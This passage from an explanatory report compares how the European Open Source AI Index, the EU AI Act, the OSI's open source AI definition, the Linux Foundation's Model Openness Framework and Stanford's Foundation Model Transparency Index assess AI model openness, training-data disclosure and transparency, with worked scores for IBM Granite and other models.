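The European index grades data openness without requiring developers to release their data. In *Assessing data transparency* (2026), Dick Blankvoort of the index team distinguishes four levels of disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. The index counts any one of them as satisfactory, so a model could apparently do well on the data criteria with only a list of sources. The OSAID would also require details of how the developer selected, labelled and filtered the data. Blankvoort advises anyone who relies on an "open-data" model to check that the data is open enough for their purpose.

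A model with closed grades on both data criteria can still score highly, though not quite 12 out of 14. Its licence grade can be at most partial, because the European Open Source AI Index gives full marks only if approved licences cover all the data sources. Under the 2024 rule of Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, it would score at most:

11 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 = 11.5 out of 14, or 82%

Few real models would reach this score, because a developer that hides its data sources will struggle to earn full marks for the datasheet, the preprint or the peer-reviewed paper. If the datasheet were rated closed and both papers partial, the score would fall to 9.5, or 68%.

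Even so, 82% is hard to reconcile with Dingemanse's warning that a definition without clear data requirements is toothless. Doubling the weight of each data criterion would only lower the model's score to 11.5 out of 16, or 72%. Each would need more than five and a half times the weight of any other criterion to bring the score below 50%. If the team believes that data is essential, it would do better to cap the total score of any model with closed data.

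In the index's defence, it publishes the individual grades, so readers can see two closed data criteria whatever the total is. Dingemanse was also criticising a definition that would award a single label, which wouldn't show the grade for each criterion. But publishing the grades doesn't help people who look only at the ranking. An undated placeholder on the index's news page suggests that the team may take a firmer line, since its title states that open source generative AI must include full access to training data sources.

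### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act exempts open source developers from some duties without requiring them to publish their training data. Under Article 53, the main duties of companies that provide general-purpose models are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Open source providers are exempt from the first two duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

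To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Models that pose a "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, don't get the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that limit use to research or, like Llama 2's, exclude companies with too many users.

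As Open Future notes, the Act doesn't require open source developers to publish their training data or license it openly. This weakens the argument that a strict OSI definition would harm developers, because a model could fail the definition and still get the exemption. The Act also exempts some models that neither side of the data dispute would call open source.

The Commission published a template for the training summary in July 2025. Providers use it to report the types and approximate amounts of data, the names of large public datasets, and the main web domains they scraped text from. Most companies list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, while small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The OSAID requires a list of all publicly available training data, so a summary that satisfies the Commission could fall well short of that requirement,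 and it would not contain enough information to rebuild a model.

The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could begin enforcing it in August 2026. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes Mozilla-supported research that assessed the few summaries developers had published. Many of these came from the open source community, which the article credits with leading in transparency.

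### The OSI's review of its definition

The OSI always expected to revise version 1.0. At a conference in October 2025, it presented its board with recommended steps towards an updated version, according to All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025). The analyst firm RedMonk wrote in 2026 that adoption had been minimal after two years, and that open source AI would have to be defined along a spectrum.

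The OSI has since helped to write a stricter rule on data. On 29 May 2026, digital ministers from the G7 countries approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness, which the Open Source Initiative (2026) says followed a three-month partnership. The vocabulary's criteria for open source AI broadly follow the OSAID, but EOLE reports that developers may withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and must provide information about what is missing. The company with 100,000 private conversations would not meet this requirement.

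The G7 also adopted a separate label, "Open Source AI with Open Data", for systems whose developers release everything, including the full training data. In *Open Source when it comes to AI needs to meet something*, Chambers (2026) quotes the OSI's explanation of the label. It gives supporters of full release a name for the systems they want, but the term "open source AI" is not reserved for those systems.

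In autumn 2026, the OSI began holding small meetings about the future of the definition (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026). It held the first in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October and scheduled another in Barcelona for 27 October. The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, so participants may report what was said but not who said it. When the OSI published a post about the first meeting on 10 November, its website still listed version 1.0 as the current definition.

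## Completeness and transparency: the Linux Foundation's classes and Stanford's index

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework (MOF) falls between the OSI's single threshold and the European index's long scale. It has three successively higher thresholds, and the highest one a model passes determines its class. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) instead measures how much companies tell the public about their models, so a company can score well without releasing anything people can download.

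### What a developer releases, and on what terms

People use "open" to mean that a developer published something, that its licence lets others use it freely, or that it is thorough. White, Haddad and colleagues, who introduced the MOF in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), think this has made the word vague and confusing, so they separate completeness from openness. Completeness is about which of a model's components the developer releases, and openness is about whether the licences on those components let anyone use, study, modify and redistribute them for any purpose.

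A model can do well on completeness and badly on openness, or the reverse. BLOOM's developers released far more than most, but White and colleagues call the model "source-available" instead of open, because its Responsible AI License (RAIL) forbids some uses. A model released as weights alone under Apache 2.0 would be open but very incomplete. White and colleagues also cite a finding that about 65% of models and 72% of datasets on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them, had no licence.

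### The three classes

LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's branch for AI projects, published version 1.0 of *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* in December 2024. The specification lists 17 components, two of which are optional (sample outputs and metadata). Each class requires everything in the class below it and more.

| Class | Components it adds | What users can do with them |
|---|---|---|
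| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Run the model, train it further, build products |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Code for training and testing, code for running the model, evaluation code and data, supporting libraries and tools | Understand the training, check benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science Model | Research paper, datasets, data preprocessing code, intermediate weights saved during training | Audit the whole process, reproduce a similar model |

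Only Class I requires developers to release training data. The other two classes require a data card summarising the data, but the specification only recommends what the card should cover. A developer can therefore reveal very little about its data and still qualify. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* cites a model that had a Class III rating in January 2025 even though its training data was undisclosed.

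Even in Class I, datasets can come under any licence or none, although every other required component needs an open licence. Developers may also link to raw datasets online if they supply the code that processed them. A Class I model therefore gives people access to the data without necessarily giving them the right to reuse it.

### Developers grade themselves

LF AI & Data built a website, the Model Openness Tool, to apply the framework. Users answer 16 questions about their model's components and licences, and the tool calculates a class. LF AI & Data describes the result as a "self-service score".

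The tool's obvious weakness is that the person answering often wants a good result. A developer might say it has released its training code when it has released only part, and the tool can't detect this from the answers alone. Even honest developers have to interpret the rules. The specification requires training code for Class II, but its detailed entry says only that the full code "should" be distributed, while fine-tuning code "must" be. A developer could read this as permission to withhold the main training loop.

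Outsiders can check some of the answers, because the specification asks developers to include a file listing each component and its licence. The European index has a team to do such checking. The team can make mistakes, as it apparently did with Crystal, but it isn't grading its own models.

Self-assessment matters more if other organisations rely on the result. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, recommends the MOF as the reference standard for judging the openness of AI systems proposed for recognition as digital public goods. Whoever grants that recognition would need to verify the developers' answers.

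### Where the OSI's test falls among the classes

During the drafting of the OSAID, volunteers made a checklist from the MOF's components. The Open Source Initiative suggests thinking of the OSAID's requirements as "a bar overlayed on the MOF range of classes", but the components don't divide into required ones below the bar and optional ones above it.

| Component | Lowest MOF class that requires it | OSI checklist |
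|---|---|---|
| Architecture | III | Required |
| Final weights | III | Required |
| Technical report, data card | III | Possible sources of data information |
| Evaluation results | III | Optional |
| Model card | III | Optional |
| Training and testing code | II | Required |
| Code for running the model | II | Required |
| Supporting libraries and tools | II | Required |
| Evaluation code and data | II | Optional |
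| Data preprocessing code | I | Required |
| Datasets, research paper | I | Possible sources of data information |
| Intermediate weights | I | Optional |

A model without a model card or evaluation results can pass the OSAID but doesn't qualify even for Class III. A Class II model can fail the OSAID because its developer withheld the preprocessing code or its data card is too sparse. A Class I model should almost always pass, since the Open Source Initiative says releasing the datasets should satisfy its data requirements. The only doubt is about licences, because the checklist, unlike the definition itself, specifies approved terms for datasets.

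The OSAID is therefore as strict as Class I about preprocessing code, looser than Class I about data, and looser than Class III about some documentation. The hospital model trained on unpublished patient records could meet the OSAID but could not rise above Class II. The MOF specification calls for developers to document any privacy-related limits on sharing, but does not state that this excuses them from providing the data.

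### When one item is missing

The MOF and the European index cover many of the same items, including weights, training code, data, model cards and licences. The MOF also includes evaluation code and intermediate weights, while the index includes a peer-reviewed paper and a description of the hardware. They differ more in how they handle missing items.

If a developer released everything except a model card, the model would get 13 points out of 14, or 93%, under the European index's 2024 scoring rule, but it would not qualify for any class in the MOF.

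One example is Granite Code, a programming model IBM released in 2024. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Granite Code* entry, IBM shared the data for both the base model and the end model, but its code repository contains no training code. The index gives credit for the data, but in the MOF, Granite Code could reach Class III at best, the same class as a model whose developer keeps all its training data secret.

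The two frameworks differ even more over BLOOMZ. It ranks near the top of the index, but neither it nor Llama 2 qualifies for any MOF class, because the licences on their weights restrict use.

Keeping a model out of a class makes sense when the missing component is essential to the purpose of that class. Nobody can properly check benchmark claims without the evaluation code, so a model that lacks it shouldn't be in Class II. The rule on model cards is harder to defend, because people can build a product on openly licensed weights even if the model has no card.

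### Points for disclosure

The FMTI scores companies that develop foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people adapt for many products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored 10 developers on 100 indicators, and two more editions have followed. Each indicator is worth one point, and the FMTI team judges a company mainly by its practices for its flagship model.

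In the 2025 edition of Stanford's index, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team wrote the other six from public information, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two team members scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the remaining cases by discussion. Companies could then respond before the scores became final.

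Companies earn most of the points in Stanford's index by disclosing information, whether or not they release anything else. Only one indicator covers whether the weights are open. Writer, an American company that keeps its flagship model's weights closed, came second in 2025 with 72 points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which released their weights, scored 32, 31 and 26. A company can also get a point for explaining what it can't disclose. IBM earned the point about payments to data suppliers partly by stating that one of its contracts forbids it to reveal the terms.

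Companies with open weights still averaged 50 points, against 35 for the others. Most of that lead comes from IBM, and the other four open-weight companies averaged only 39. The FMTI excludes universities and non-profits, so it doesn't cover Apertus and OLMo, two of the leading models in the European index.

### Comparing the three editions

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Who wrote the reports |
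|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The FMTI team, from public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Seven companies, and the FMTI team for the other six |

The exact average in 2025 was 40.69. IBM had the highest score, and xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest, 14.

These averages don't form a single trend. Much of the rise in 2024 happened because companies could publish new information in their reports. In 2025 the team wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and kept only nine unchanged. Some became harder to meet. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it must list the capabilities it optimised for in the later stages of training.

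The companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would be 49, and the apparent fall would be about half as large. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the website of Stanford CRFM, which runs the index (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

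Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Meta's fell at least partly because the company now discloses less. It published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, and it no longer says how many chips it used for training.

Mistral's fall is harder to interpret. The 2024 edition scored Mistral 7B, whose weights are open, and the 2025 edition scored Mistral Medium 3, whose weights are closed. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that the reports they wrote for companies scored about half as much as the reports companies wrote themselves, partly because companies can disclose things that an outside search would never find. The team chose flagship models as of May 2025, so Mistral's 2025 score doesn't describe Mistral Large 3, the open-weight model that the European index lists.

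Companies also disclosed less on some of the nine unchanged indicators, which allow a fairer comparison. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company gave this information in 2025.

### Why IBM ranks first in one index and 71st in the other

IBM scored 95 points in the FMTI, the highest score in any edition, but its Granite family ranks 71st out of 123 in the European Open Source AI Index of August 2026. The table compares all five companies whose flagship models had open weights in the 2025 FMTI.

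| Company | FMTI score, 2025 | Model in the FMTI | European index position, 2026 | Same model in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Granite 3.3 | 71st | No, the index lists Granite 4.0 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Jamba 1.6 | 87th | No, the index lists Jamba 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | DeepSeek-R1 | 66th | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | Llama 4 | 86th | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Qwen 3 | 118th | Unclear |

DeepSeek's FMTI score is a third of IBM's, yet DeepSeek-R1 ranks five places above IBM's Granite in the European index. Ties could account for those five places, but the two models are still strikingly close given the companies' FMTI scores.

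Much of the gap comes from what each index counts. IBM earned all 34 points for the inputs to its model. These include separate points for computing power, energy, carbon emissions, water and cost, which IBM put at about $10 million for one Granite model. The European index has a single criterion for hardware. IBM also earned 33 of the 36 points for what happens after release, which the European index barely considers.

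The two indexes also assess data differently. IBM doesn't distribute its training data to the public, but Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives it the point for outside access because an independent firm, Schellman, could see the data during a certification audit. IBM earned another point for describing its data well enough for others to replicate it. For this point, the FMTI borrows two conditions from the OSAID, a list of all public training data and a list of all data available from third parties. It omits the OSAID's requirement to describe the rest, so IBM didn't have to say anything about datasets it had made itself. Even so, judging by the published scores, at most one other company, Writer, earned this point.

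As of April 2026, the European Open Source AI Index's *Granite* entry described the training data as a mix of available and internal datasets. Under the index's criteria, this should earn a partial grade. The entry listed no datasheet, and the paper was still forthcoming.

The two teams reached opposite conclusions about training code. IBM told the FMTI team where to find an open version of the code it had used for the first stage of training. This earned IBM the point, because the FMTI doesn't require released code to match what a company uses internally. The European index's team found no training code, so it gave no credit for code documentation either. It may have overlooked IBM's repository or decided not to count it. Under the 2024 rule, partial grades on both criteria would add one point to Granite's score, which could move it up many places.

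Part of the remaining gap comes from what each index scores. The FMTI scores a company, so IBM could answer questions about Granite 3.3 with figures for Granite 3.0. The European index grades one version of a model family, so what IBM published about older versions doesn't make up for a missing paper on Granite 4.0. A bank choosing a supplier might reasonably care more about IBM's FMTI score, while a researcher who wants to rebuild Granite would learn more from the European index.

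### Whether outsiders can challenge the scores

*MusGO* (2025), which adapts the European index's approach for music generators, objects that the FMTI "does not allow individual data points to be scrutinised or contested".

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports on all 13 companies, so anyone can scrutinise them. IBM's report gives the company's answer to each question, the score, a short justification and the rule for awarding the point. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) had already given an answer, a score and a justification for each indicator.

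The objection about contesting scores is more accurate. In 2025 companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators each, and their scores rose by almost 10 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues describe no similar stage for the public, whereas anyone may propose a change to the European index, even if few outsiders do. Outside challenges would be useful because the Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues declare and state did not affect the results. Someone who thinks an auditor's private access shouldn't count as access to data can read exactly why IBM got that point, but has no formal way to dispute it.
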